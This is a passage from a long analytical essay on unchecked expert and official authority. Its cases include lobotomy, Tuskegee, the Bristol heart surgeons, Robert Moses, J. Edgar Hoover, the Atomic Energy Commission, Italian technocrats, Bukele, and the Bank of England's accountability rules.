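In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating psychiatric patients by having a surgeon destroy connections between the front of the brain and the rest. In 1936 he reported substantial improvement in 14 of his first 20 cases. The next year he called the operation "always safe" without citing any adverse events, as *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* points out. The historian Elliot Valenstein later criticised his haste, poor selection of patients and lack of follow-up, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

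Other surgeons had operated on psychiatric patients in 1891 and 1910 but attracted little notice. One reason Moniz attracted more, according to Jansson (1998) in *Controversial Psychosurgery Resulted in a Nobel Prize*, is that doctors everywhere already respected him for inventing a way to X-ray the brain's blood vessels. That invention was valuable, but it wasn't evidence that he knew how to treat schizophrenia.

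By the end of the 1930s, doctors had noticed harmful changes in the personalities of lobotomy patients. In 1948 a Swedish professor reported that a mother had said of her daughter, "her soul is in some way lost". A year later Moniz received half of the Nobel Prize in medicine for the operation. By then, American surgeons had performed about 10,000 lobotomies.

Hospital directors were among the people best placed to object, but they had reasons not to. Mental hospitals were badly overcrowded, and in 1946 psychiatric patients filled nearly half of all public hospital beds in the United States. To a director, a patient who stopped shouting and could go home was a success. Some patients never gave informed consent, according to *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, and few patients in locked wards could get anyone to act on a complaint.

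The published results also looked good. Researchers followed 9,284 patients who had the operation in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954, and recorded 41% as recovered or greatly improved, 28% slightly improved, 25% unchanged, 2% worse and 4% dead. But these figures include no comparison with similar patients who did not have the operation, and some patients would have recovered without it. The figures also depend on what doctors meant by improvement. Nurses and doctors described patients after surgery as dull, childlike and docile, and an observer who mainly wanted patients to be calm could have counted many of them as better.

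Jansson, a psychiatrist who had belonged to the assembly that awards the prize, sees no reason for indignation, because doctors in the 1940s had no alternative. That defence is fair for schizophrenia, where 30% of the English patients recovered. It is weaker for depression and similar disorders, where 63% recovered, because electric shock treatment had been available since 1938 and Jansson himself calls it very effective for severe depression.

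Lobotomy declined mainly because chlorpromazine, the first effective drug for schizophrenia, gave hospitals another way to calm patients after it appeared in 1952. Criticism from professionals and public horror also played a part, but no Western medical body had stopped the operation while it was popular. The Soviet Union banned it in 1950, after psychiatrists argued that the injury to the brain mattered more than the change in behaviour. According to *Banning the Soviet Lobotomy* (2017), that argument had become entangled in politics. In 1948 the same government had suppressed genetics, which shows that a government with the power to overrule scientists can also use it unwisely.

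This was chiefly a failure of measurement. Most of the doctors wanted to help, and more skilful surgeons would have caused fewer haemorrhages but left patients just as dull and docile. Swayze (1995) reviewed the period in *Frontal leukotomy and related psychosurgical procedures in the era before antipsychotics (1935-1954)* and concluded that new treatments need long-term studies with a comparison group. Such studies have since overturned other popular treatments.

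### Research that was not for the patients

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow about 400 Black men with syphilis and about 200 without it around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how untreated syphilis progressed. Its doctors told the men that they had "bad blood" and offered them free examinations, meals and burial money. Penicillin became the standard treatment for syphilis in the 1940s, but the doctors withheld it from the men and tried to keep others from giving it to them. Estimates of how many men died of syphilis or its complications range from 28 to more than 100.

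The researchers published about a dozen papers on the study, starting in 1936, and any doctor who read one could see that they were leaving a treatable disease untreated. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a heart specialist in Detroit, wrote to protest and got no reply. Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, complained the following year. In 1969 the government convened a panel made up almost entirely of doctors, which advised continuing the study. Buxtun eventually gave his documents to a journalist. The Associated Press published the story in July 1972, and the government ended the study within months.

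Tuskegee was not the only such study. In 1966, Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, described 22 studies in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in which researchers had endangered people who often didn't know they were research subjects. In one, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into elderly patients and told them only that they would receive "some cells". In another, researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to children in an institution for the intellectually disabled. Only two of the 50 examples Beecher originally collected mentioned consent.

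Journal editors and reviewers read each study before publication and could have objected. A few people inside the hospitals did object. Three young doctors in Brooklyn refused to inject the cells and resigned, and a lawyer on the hospital's board went to court to see the records. New York's licensing authorities put the lead researcher on probation for a year. His colleagues later elected him president of the American Association for Cancer Research, which suggests that the episode did little harm to his standing in the profession.

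The problem with these studies was their aims. The Tuskegee study was not designed to help the men in it, so better-trained doctors or fuller records would not have helped them. The researchers wanted knowledge, which might benefit future patients and would certainly benefit their own careers, and the people they studied suffered for it. Beecher still thought the best protection was a conscientious and compassionate investigator. Governments instead gave some control to outsiders and to the subjects themselves, through ethics boards and rules on informed consent.

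### Bristol's heart surgeons

In 1984 the British government named nine hospitals as centres for heart surgery on babies under one year old. It hoped that surgeons who saw more of these rare cases would get better at them. One of the nine was the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which never reached the recommended number of operations. A public inquiry later examined the medical records of over 1,800 children and heard witnesses for 96 days. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) estimated that between 30 and 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English centre. Bristol's death rate was probably double the national one, and the difference was not due to sicker patients. The estimate compares totals, so it can't identify which babies would have lived elsewhere.

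James Wisheart, the senior of the two surgeons, had kept a log of his open-heart operations since 1975 and compiled a yearly summary for his colleagues. By 1990 the surgeons could have seen from the figures they had that Bristol was doing worse than other centres. But their results that year were unusually good, and they took comfort from them.

With so few operations, one good year is weak evidence that a centre is good. Suppose each centre operates on 40 babies a year, and a typical centre loses 10% of them while a poor one loses 20%. That is an average of four deaths a year at the typical centre and eight at the poor one. By luck alone, the poor centre will have five or fewer deaths in about one year out of six, but its chance of averaging five or fewer over five years is below 1%. According to the BRI Inquiry, Wisheart's summaries included results for the previous four or five years,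 so small numbers only partly excuse the delay.

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the hospital's chief executive, John Roylance, in 1990 and then began collecting his own data. Nobody told him he was wrong to do this, but he was told to check his figures and discuss them with colleagues, including those whose work worried him. Roylance had made clear that staff should not bring him problems to solve, and Wisheart was both the hospital's medical director and one of its surgeons. The inquiry described a "club culture" in which a few people had too much control.

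Nobody outside the hospital was monitoring the quality of its care either. The advisory group that oversaw the nine centres thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons was doing so, and the College thought the advisory group or the hospital was. By 1992, one member and one official of the group had evidence of Bristol's high death rate but did not share it with the rest.

On 11 January 1995, Bristol's doctors met to discuss the next day's operation on a child named Joshua Loveday. Bolsin advised against it. They went ahead, and Joshua died on the operating table. His death finally led to an outside review, and the hospital all but stopped children's heart surgery until a new surgeon arrived. In 1998 the General Medical Council found both surgeons and Roylance, who was also a doctor, guilty of serious professional misconduct. It struck Wisheart and Roylance off the medical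 register and barred the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, from operating on children for three years. The profession did discipline its own members, but more than ten years after people first raised concerns.

The inquiry said this was "not an account of bad people". The surgeons wanted the babies to live, and deaths are easy to count. The hospital lacked skill, in a broad sense that includes organisation. It had no full-time children's heart surgeon and too few nurses trained to care for children, and its heart specialists worked in a different building from its surgeons. An ethics board would have found nothing wrong with the team's intentions. The babies needed somebody outside the team whose job was to compare its results with other hospitals' and who could stop the operations. British heart surgeons later began publishing their death rates.

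### Trust after the pandemic

Doctors' standing with the American public has fallen sharply since 2020, though the size of the fall depends on the survey question. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) analysed 24 rounds of an internet survey with 443,455 participants. The share who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" dropped from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, and trust declined in every social group the study examined.

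The participants were volunteers from commercial panels, and mostly different people answered each time. The researchers weighted the responses to match the population. The question was about handling the coronavirus outbreak until August 2022, and about doing what is right in general after that. When 4,001 people answered both versions in 2023, their answers correlated at 0.76, so people who gave high marks on one version tended to do so on the other. The two versions could still produce different percentages.

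Most of the early fall was a move from strong trust to moderate trust. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* (2026) used the same survey data and found that the share answering "a lot" fell by 22 percentage points before 2023, while the share answering either "a lot" or "some" fell by only 6 points. Both shares have been fairly flat since 2023. Harvard Medicine (2025) reported that the same survey project found just over 40% with a lot of confidence in April 2025.

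People think better of their own doctor than of doctors and hospitals in general. In August 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a random sample of 1,904 adults and found that 87% were confident of getting trustworthy health information from their own doctor, nurse or other main provider, almost the same as the 88% in September 2024. Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* reported that 57% of people rated doctors' honesty and ethics highly in December 2025. That was 20 points below the 2020 peak but slightly above the 53% a year earlier, a figure reported in AORN's *Latest Gallup Poll Rates Nurses Highest as Most Trusted Again*.

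The fall in trust doesn't follow medical performance closely. It continued through 2021, when highly effective vaccines became available faster than almost anyone had expected. Perlis and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they asked people with little trust to explain why, and had an AI model sort 200 of the answers by theme. The largest group, 35%, thought doctors or hospitals put money before patients, and 27.5% complained of poor or negligent care. Many of these people doubted doctors' aims more than their skill, so better results alone may not restore their trust.

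Patients who distrust a doctor's advice can usually refuse it. In 2023, 86% of people who trusted doctors and hospitals a lot had a Covid vaccination, against 68% of everyone else, though the difference doesn't prove that distrust kept people from the vaccine. The patients whom the admissions system sent home could not refuse its decision. Individual refusals also don't change the profession's legal position, and American states still leave licensing mostly to boards on which doctors hold most of the seats.

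### What famous failures leave out

We can't use lobotomy, Tuskegee, Beecher's examples and Bristol to estimate how often insulated doctors fail, because they are famous cases. Beecher came closest to measuring a rate when he read 100 consecutive studies of human subjects from 1964 in one good journal and thought 12 of them unethical, but that figure rests on one man's judgement of one journal. A count of known scandals also leaves out failures that nobody exposed, so it could make self-regulation look safer than it was.

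The BRI Inquiry also warned that when investigators single out a few letters and meetings from everything else happening in a busy hospital, they make them look more obvious than they were at the time. Bolsin's warning stands out now because he was right. Hospital managers receive mistaken warnings too, but those don't lead to inquiries.

The other English centres for babies' heart surgery had the same national staff shortages as Bristol and were equally free of outside monitoring, yet in most years their death rate was about half of Bristol's. Doctors elsewhere kept improving without outside oversight, so the lack of it didn't make surgeons bad at their work, but it did allow Bristol's unit, which had fallen behind, to stay behind for years.

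## Appointed officials who delivered results

Legislatures deliberately protected central bankers and doctors from interference. Other appointed officials had little legal protection, yet elected politicians found it very hard to overrule or remove them. Their cases more closely fit the claim that good performance can lead to unchecked authority, because their power depended more on results and reputation.

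### How agencies earn deference

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) studied three American government departments between 1862 and 1928. He calls an agency autonomous when politicians defer to what its officials want, even though the politicians would have preferred something else. He argues that an agency gains autonomy when people believe it provides something nobody else can, and when its supporters come from many groups that otherwise have little in common. The autonomy doesn't last if politicians can easily get the same service elsewhere.

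Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Agriculture Department, wanted control of the national forest reserves, which belonged to the Interior Department. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicised its work and won the support of women's clubs, conservationists, western ranchers and a national business group. In 1905 Congress gave him control of the reserves. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not planned for, and his opponents could do little about it.

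The Interior Department had far more land and money but much less influence. In 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to irrigate dry land in the West. Within about a decade its officials had squandered the money, and Congress put all of the projects under outside review. So officials who performed well got less oversight than those who performed badly. Carpenter concludes that autonomy was "not captured but earned", which is about as close as any historian comes to the claim examined here.

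However, it is hard to tell whether politicians deferred to these officials or agreed with them. Carpenter sees the closing of small post offices as a sign that the Post Office was independent, because Republican supporters lost their jobs. The political scientist Samuel Kernell thinks Congress wanted the closures and let the Post Office take the blame. In notes on Carpenter's article *State building through reputation building*, one reader calls Kernell's evidence persuasive. Pinchot's authority could also be taken away. President William Taft fired him in 1910 for publicly attacking the interior secretary, though the forests stayed with the Agriculture Department.

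### Robert Moses and the bridge tolls

Robert Moses never won an election, but between the 1920s and the 1960s he built much of modern New York, including Jones Beach, hundreds of playgrounds and most of the region's parkways. At one point he held twelve public posts. His most important post was at the Triborough Bridge Authority. According to Baruch College's *MTA Bridges and Tunnels*, the state created the authority in 1933 after the Depression halted the city's attempts to build the bridge. Moses opened the bridge in 1936, and tolls soon brought in more money than the authority needed to repay its debts.

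A public authority like Triborough sells bonds to fund construction and repays investors from tolls. Politicians expected it to close once it had paid off its debt. In 1937 Moses drafted changes to the law that let Triborough keep issuing new bonds and spend its tolls on new projects, so it never had to close. He also wrote the authority's powers into its contracts with bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts, so the legislature could not simply take those powers back. When Triborough later merged with other authorities, *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 552-A* (Public.Law) preserved "all pledges, covenants, agreements and trusts" they had made.

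*The Power Broker III*, an extract from the journalist Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), describes how Robert Moses had turned the state's humble park agencies into a body that was in practice independent of the state government. He then saw that a public authority could give him the same independence in the city. Nobody else noticed, including Fiorello La Guardia, who was elected mayor in 1933 and talked to Moses mainly about parks. Moses's reputation for getting things built helped him obtain these powers, but he kept them through careful legal drafting that few people had read.

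The people who lost most were those whose homes stood in the way of Moses's roads. In the early 1950s he routed one mile of the Cross Bronx Expressway through the homes of 1,530 families in East Tremont. Residents proposed a route two blocks away that would have spared nearly all of them, but he refused to consider it. Meanwhile the subways decayed. Triborough "resisted sharing its wealth" with public transport, according to The Village Voice's *New York's Master Builders*.

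Moses did not always win. In 1939 he wanted to build a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan, but the War Department refused permission, and the city got a tunnel instead. The department had its own legal power to refuse and didn't depend on his tolls, whereas city politicians relied on him for projects they could not otherwise afford.

Mayor John Lindsay tried to take over Triborough's surplus in 1966, but the state legislature turned him down. Governor Nelson Rockefeller succeeded in 1968 by merging Triborough into a new transport authority. The bondholders could have fought the merger in court, but Chase Manhattan, the bank that represented them, settled. Its president was the governor's brother David. The contracts could evidently be overcome, but it took a governor with unusual connections. Moses, aged 79, lost his title and stayed on as a consultant for $35,000 a year.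 The Village Voice cites a newspaper report that Rockefeller had promised him another bridge, which the state never built.

Historians disagree about Caro's portrait. In *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), a collection edited by Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson, Jackson argued that New York would have found it much harder to recover from its later decline without what Moses built. He also pointed out that other American cities, without Moses, used the same federal money to build highways through poor districts. If so, Caro exaggerated how much one man changed the city. But the disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without Moses, and it does not refute Caro's account of the bond contracts. Other cities may have built equally harmful roads, but their voters could more easily remove the people responsible.

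### J. Edgar Hoover and the files

J. Edgar Hoover took over the federal Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, in 1924, when it was small and notorious for corruption. He dismissed political appointees, recruited lawyers and accountants, built up a national fingerprint collection and opened a crime laboratory. In the 1930s his agents tracked down several famous bank robbers, and newspapers and films portrayed them as heroes.

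Hoover also controlled much of what the public knew about his record. In 1942 eight German saboteurs landed on American beaches. One of them, George Dasch, turned himself in and told the FBI where to find the others. Hoover announced the arrests without mentioning this, and the public assumed that his agents had solved the case. Americans were judging him by a record that left out important facts, like that of the hospital that never counted certain deaths as failures.

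Unlike Moses, Hoover had no contract or fixed term to protect him. He served under eight presidents, and any of them could have had him removed, but they all kept him. Lyndon Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement at 70. Richard Nixon wanted him to go in 1971 but could not bring himself to insist, and told aides that Hoover might bring others down with him. Hoover died in office in May 1972, after 48 years.

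In March 1971 burglars stole papers from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent them to newspapers. The papers led reporters to COINTELPRO, a secret programme the FBI had run since 1956. A Senate committee under Frank Church later investigated the intelligence agencies. Its staff described the programme as covert action to "disrupt and discredit" people and groups the FBI considered a threat to the social order, according to a history by the U.S. Senate. Targets included the movement against the Vietnam War, elected officials and Martin Luther King Jr. In 1964 the FBI sent King an anonymous letter and a recording from bugs in his hotel rooms. He took this as an attempt to make him kill himself.

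The committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents before it reported in April 1976. It traced the abuses back to Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and blamed others besides Hoover. Presidents of both parties had asked the FBI for political information about their opponents, and these improper requests left them badly placed to discipline Hoover. Attorneys general had seldom asked how the FBI got its information.

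Many people in Washington believed that Hoover kept damaging files on politicians and would use them. He did keep such files, but his secretary destroyed some of his papers after his death, so historians can't be sure how often he threatened anyone. The historian Beverly Gage, in *G-Man* (2022), attributes his power more to his popularity and to the many powerful people who agreed with him. Both explanations are plausible, and secrecy helped him in either case, because politicians who feared the files left him alone and the public admired him without knowing what he did. As the public learned more, the share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the FBI fell from 84% in 1965 to 37% in 1975, according to Gallup.

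The FBI's record of good results under J. Edgar Hoover was partly real. An outside expert who checked its fingerprint files or laboratory would have found competent work but learned nothing about the bureau's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. Congress mostly examined what Hoover chose to show it. The most important evidence of abuse came from burglars who stole files from an FBI office, which suggests that official oversight had failed. Congress later limited FBI directors to ten years in office.

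### The agency that promoted what it regulated

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to put nuclear technology under civilian control. In 1954 it gave the commission the two jobs of encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The commissioners were supposed to protect the public without imposing "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry", according to the NRC's *Our History*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the work on safety.)

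The AEC helped build the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. By the late 1960s electricity companies were ordering reactors so quickly that people spoke of a "great bandwagon market". According to an official NRC history, nobody had anticipated the boom. Some of the commission's early standing rested on promises. According to Energy from Thorium, a website that campaigns for a different kind of reactor, the commission's first leaders privately thought useful nuclear power was years away, but kept quiet because they feared that saying so would help those who wanted the military back in charge.

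Politicians had few other sources of advice. The commission employed or paid most of the country's nuclear experts, and much of what they knew was secret. A single congressional committee handled almost all nuclear legislation, and most of its members wanted the industry to grow. The commission had the uniqueness that Carpenter describes, but secrecy laws and government money had created much of it.

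In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. Its scientists repeated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s and got much worse results, which the commission did not publish until 1973. At public hearings in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories said they doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work. No American power reactor had suffered such an accident, so the estimates didn't prove that the reactors were unsafe. But the officials who decided whether to publish them were also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

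During the 1960s, critics attacked the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, the siting of power stations and the environment. By 1974, according to the NRC, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted different agencies to do the two jobs. Supporters had good reason to agree, because a distrusted regulator had become a problem for the industry too. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the commission, and the new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

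Congress could do this without losing the expertise it needed. It moved the safety staff into the NRC and most of the others into a research agency, so reactors stayed under supervision while new engineers trained. The hospital's board would have been in a much better position if it could have kept the admissions system running under someone else's control.

The separation still depends on politicians respecting it. In 2025, three Democratic members of Congress reminded the energy secretary that the split was meant to raise public confidence in nuclear safety, which they believed was now under threat (American Nuclear Society, *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE*, 2025). That September, the NRC's chair confirmed in testimony that an Energy Department lawyer had said the agency would be expected to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had approved (Camacho,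 Portuondo and Behr, *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*, 2025). Two agencies can have separate names and staff while one has real authority over the other's decisions.

### Italy's replaceable experts

Twice since 2011, Italy has made an unelected economist prime minister in a crisis. In November 2011, investors feared that the government could not repay its debts and demanded more than 7% a year to lend to it for ten years. Silvio Berlusconi resigned, and the president appointed Mario Monti, a former European commissioner, who formed a cabinet with no elected politicians. Monti raised taxes and the pension age. By the time he left, the rate had fallen to about 4.5%, though much of the fall was due to the European Central Bank's promise to do whatever it took to preserve the euro.

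Mario Draghi, who made that promise, became Italy's prime minister in February 2021. He led a coalition of nearly all the main parties, sped up the country's vaccination campaign and oversaw a strong economic recovery.

Both men needed the confidence of parliament and lost it. In December 2012 Berlusconi's party withdrew its support from Monti, who resigned, led a new alliance into the election and won only about a tenth of the vote. In July 2022 three parties in Draghi's coalition refused to back him in a confidence vote, and he resigned the next day, although he was still one of the most popular politicians in Italy. Giorgia Meloni, whose party had stayed out of his government, won the election that followed.

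Parliament could withdraw Monti's or Draghi's authority without proving that he had done anything wrong. Neither had money of his own to govern with, and other politicians were ready to take over, so members of parliament would accept the consequences of removing either man. This also meant that parties could bring down a competent government for selfish reasons, and some Italians thought they did so in 2022.

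The check was weaker when the two men took office. In November 2011 members of parliament believed that rejecting Monti might bankrupt the country, and they approved him by huge majorities. Once the crisis had eased, partly because of what he and the European Central Bank had done, they had a real choice again. Monti's good performance made him easier to replace, the opposite of its effect on Moses. But Monti was in office for little more than a year, so nobody knows whether ten years of success would have made him indispensable.

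### El Salvador and a popular president

Nayib Bukele, unlike the officials above, won his authority in elections. For decades, gangs in El Salvador had murdered, extorted money and controlled whole neighbourhoods. The homicide rate peaked in 2015 at 106 per 100,000 people, according to Latin America Reports' *El Salvador scraps presidential term limits*. By 2019, when Bukele took office, it was 38, according to Townhall, a conservative American website. By 2024 the official rate was below 2.

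Most of the fall from the peak therefore came before or during Bukele's first year, but the rate then dropped by a further 95%. The official count leaves out some killings, including those by the security forces. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: El Salvador* (2026), which is severely critical of Bukele, accepts that gang violence has declined markedly.

Most Salvadorans approve of Bukele's performance. In a poll that the newspaper *La Prensa Gráfica* published in December 2026, 88.1% approved, mostly citing security, and 8.7% disapproved (Muth, 2026, *Latest poll results in El Salvador*). A university poll in July had put his approval at 87.8% (Benavides, 2026, *Así ven los salvadoreños a Nayib Bukele luego de siete años*). Some people may be afraid to criticise a government that can detain them without trial, but fear is unlikely to explain most of his support, because his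 approval has stayed between 80% and 90% throughout his time in office, including before the mass arrests.

Bukele's party used this popularity to remove the checks on him. In 2021 it won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature and replaced all five judges of the country's highest constitutional court. It also replaced the attorney general, who was investigating officials for corruption and negotiating with gangs. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025) recounts that the new judges then allowed Bukele to seek a second consecutive term, which the constitution prohibited. The investigation mattered because if the government had secretly bargained with gangs for fewer murders, voters were wrong about what caused part of his early success. Bukele denies any such deal.

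Bukele's party had already removed the people best placed to restrain the crackdown when the state of emergency and mass arrests began in March 2022, after a wave of gang killings. Periódico Zócalo's *Casi 82 mil detenidos en la “guerra” antipandillas de El Salvador* reports that the authorities have detained 93,000 people, more than 1% of the population, and that almost 82,000 have still not had a trial.

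Human rights groups have documented torture and enforced disappearances, but their counts of prisoner deaths differ. CR Hoy's *Denuncian más de 450 muertes en cárceles de El Salvador* (2026) says that groups reported at least 450 deaths at a hearing in October 2026. Mateos's *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) says that Amnesty International had counted 470 by July and alleged crimes against humanity. Buitrago's *Régimen de excepción de Bukele* (2026) says that one Salvadoran organisation counted 554 by August and reported that 94% of the dead had no links to gangs. Outsiders can't easily check these figures because the government controls the prisons and the records. Most voters see safer streets every day but have no direct view of prison conditions.

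Bukele won re-election in 2024 with 85% of the vote. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to abolish presidential term limits, according to IntelliNews' *El Salvador removes presidential term limits as Bukele tightens grip on power* (2025). The same amendments lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and ended run-off elections. Legislators passed them without debate, according to International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025). Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, argues that they also broke the constitution's "eternity clauses", which bar amendments to the rules on alternation in the presidency.

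According to Firstpost (2025), Bukele replied that 90% of developed countries let their head of government stand for re-election indefinitely and nobody objects. Many of those countries do have no term limit for a prime minister. But in most of them, such as Italy, parliament can dismiss the prime minister at any time, and the prime minister's party has not replaced the courts' judges in a single session. Bukele has adopted indefinite re-election without these checks.

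He is running for a third term in El Salvador's election on 28 February 2027. His party has 55.1% support, while 41.2% of people name no party, according to The Rio Times' *Bukele’s Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (2026). On these figures he would probably win a fair election easily. His popularity makes people reluctant to withdraw his authority today, but popularity can fade, as Powell's did when prices rose. If Bukele's does, voters who want to replace him will depend on judges and prosecutors his party chose.

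## Limits written into grants of authority

El Salvador's constitution limited how long a president could serve, but the limit failed once one party controlled both the legislature that could change it and the judges who could object. Other limits have lasted longer. Limits are least disruptive to impose when a legislature first grants authority, because nobody depends on the new office yet. The hospital's board could have bought the admissions system on the condition that experienced bed managers stay on and doctors keep recording their own judgements. By the sixth year it could not have enforced that condition without hurting patients.

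### A goal that someone else sets

Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank of England must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. The Bank chooses interest rates, but the Treasury defines price stability in a public letter at least once a year. Its current definition is 2% inflation.

If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the governor must explain why inflation moved, what the Bank is doing about it, how long the return to target should take, and how much disruption to output the Bank will accept on the way. If inflation is still that far off three months later, the governor writes again. The Chancellor replies publicly and can say that the Bank's plan is too fast or too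 slow. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, consider this reply as important as the governor's letter.

In 1998 the economist Charles Bean estimated that inflation would be far enough from target to require a letter perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. But the Bank went ten years before it had to write one, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). It has written them much more often since 2021. When inflation reached 3.3% in March 2026, Governor Bailey (2026) mainly blamed the conflict in the Middle East, which had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and raised fuel prices. The Chancellor replied the same day, and the two offices exchanged letters again in September.

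The Bank of England can't hide a missed inflation target, because the national statistics office publishes the figures. But the governor's only penalty for a miss is having to explain it publicly. The Chancellor can change the target and replace committee members when their terms end, but can't dismiss a governor for high inflation.

Inflation has averaged 2.5% since 1997, against 7.3% in the previous thirty years, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). This comparison overstates the Bank's success, since the earlier period includes the 1970s and inflation had already fallen by 1997. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson offer better evidence in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations*. They compared ordinary government bonds with bonds that protect investors against inflation, to get a rough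 measure of the inflation investors expect, and fear, about ten years ahead. Before 1997, surprising economic news moved this measure in Britain, as it did in the United States, which then had no official target. After 1997, such news hardly moved it in Britain, apparently because investors believed the Bank would bring inflation back to target whatever happened. But Britain introduced the open letters and the Bank's independence together, so the study can't show what the letters added.

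### Overruling the expert in public

The Act also lets the Treasury overrule the Bank on interest rates, but only if it is satisfied that this is required "in the public interest and by extreme economic circumstances". The Treasury must consult the governor and put its order before Parliament. The order takes effect at once but lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and even then it lasts at most three months. While it is in force, the Bank has no legal duty to keep prices stable.

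No government has used this power. In December 1997, while Parliament was debating the bill, a minister thought even the crisis that forced the pound out of Europe's exchange-rate system in 1992 would not have justified it, though the Gulf War's effect on oil supplies might have. In 2021 Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's former chief adviser, told MPs that at the start of the pandemic officials had discussed emergency powers to make the Bank buy government debt. The Chancellor denied that he or Treasury officials had attended any such meetings, and Bailey said using the power would have been a "catastrophic mistake".

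In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the procedure deliberately discourages the government from stepping in. A government that only wants a boom before an election would have to defend its order in both Houses, and investors would probably demand higher interest on its debt straight away. A government facing a real emergency could accept those consequences. A secret override would be much easier to abuse. The Treasury also has broader powers over the Bank outside monetary policy, and during the 2008 crisis the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, asked officials whether he could use one of them to make the Bank lend to the markets.

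Canada adopted a similar rule after a damaging quarrel. In 1961 the government wanted to remove the governor of its central bank, James Coyne, but had no accepted way to overrule him. The Senate rejected the government's bill to declare his job vacant, but he resigned anyway. Since 1967 the finance minister has been able to give the bank a written order, which must be specific and public, though no minister has issued one.

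Australia recently had to decide whether to keep its treasurer's power to overrule the Reserve Bank. The treasurer must put any such order before Parliament, along with the bank's own account of the disagreement. William Spooner, the minister who defended this rule in 1959, said a government should overrule the bank only where everyone could see the effect, according to the Australian Citizens Party, a small party that made a submission on the recent changes.

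Independent reviewers recommended abolishing the power because they thought it would undermine the bank's credibility, and a bill to abolish it reached parliament in November 2023. Britain, Canada and New Zealand all have such a power in their central bank laws, although the reviewers argued that comparable countries did not, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. Many members of the public told the committee that removing the power would take away a check on unelected officials.

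In the end the government needed the Greens' votes and kept the power, according to AAP's *Reserve bank dual boards finally get green light*. Earlier in the talks, the Greens had called on the government to force the bank to cut interest rates. The government refused, but the demand shows that the reviewers' worry about political pressure was reasonable. Their worry about credibility has less support, because Australian inflation has averaged close to the bank's target since the early 1990s with the power in place.

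### Which decisions elected politicians may hand over

Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, offers a test for when a legislature may legitimately give power to officials whom politicians can't easily instruct. Tucker, who was deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, thinks unelected officials now hold too much government power. His principles, somewhat simplified, begin with five questions. The table applies them to setting interest rates and to a newer task, considering companies' effect on the climate when the Bank buys their bonds. The Bank began doing this after the Chancellor told it in 2021 that the government's economic strategy now included the move to net zero carbon emissions.

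| Question | Setting interest rates | Choosing companies' bonds on climate grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Can politicians state the goal clearly enough to see whether officials meet it? | Yes, as 2% inflation | Not really |
| Are the public's wishes fairly stable? | Mostly; both main parties have kept the target | Less so |
| Would politicians struggle to keep their own promises? | Yes, especially before elections | Possibly |
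| Do officials have tools that work? | Yes, though slowly | Uncertain |
| Can officials avoid big choices about who gains and who loses? | Mostly | No; they favour some companies over others |

The last answer on interest rates is open to dispute, because a rise hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings. Tucker's defence is that officials should not make such effects their goal, and that a legislature can offset them through taxes and benefits. The Bank can't use this defence when it chooses between companies. A senior Bank official observed that staff couldn't tell from the words "achieve net zero" which bonds to trade. A House of Lords committee asked the Chancellor to be clearer, but the Treasury refused on the ground that the Bank was independent, which left the Bank to make a political choice.

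A task that passes these tests still needs rules for how officials carry it out. In Tucker's scheme, the legislature should set the officials' goal and powers, say how they must make decisions, and require them to explain how they will use their discretion. It should also be able to examine their work, and should settle in advance what happens in an emergency. The Bank does well on most of these requirements when it sets interest rates. A nine-member committee decides by vote, the Chancellor appoints four of its members, and a Treasury observer may speak but not vote. The power to overrule the Bank covers emergencies.

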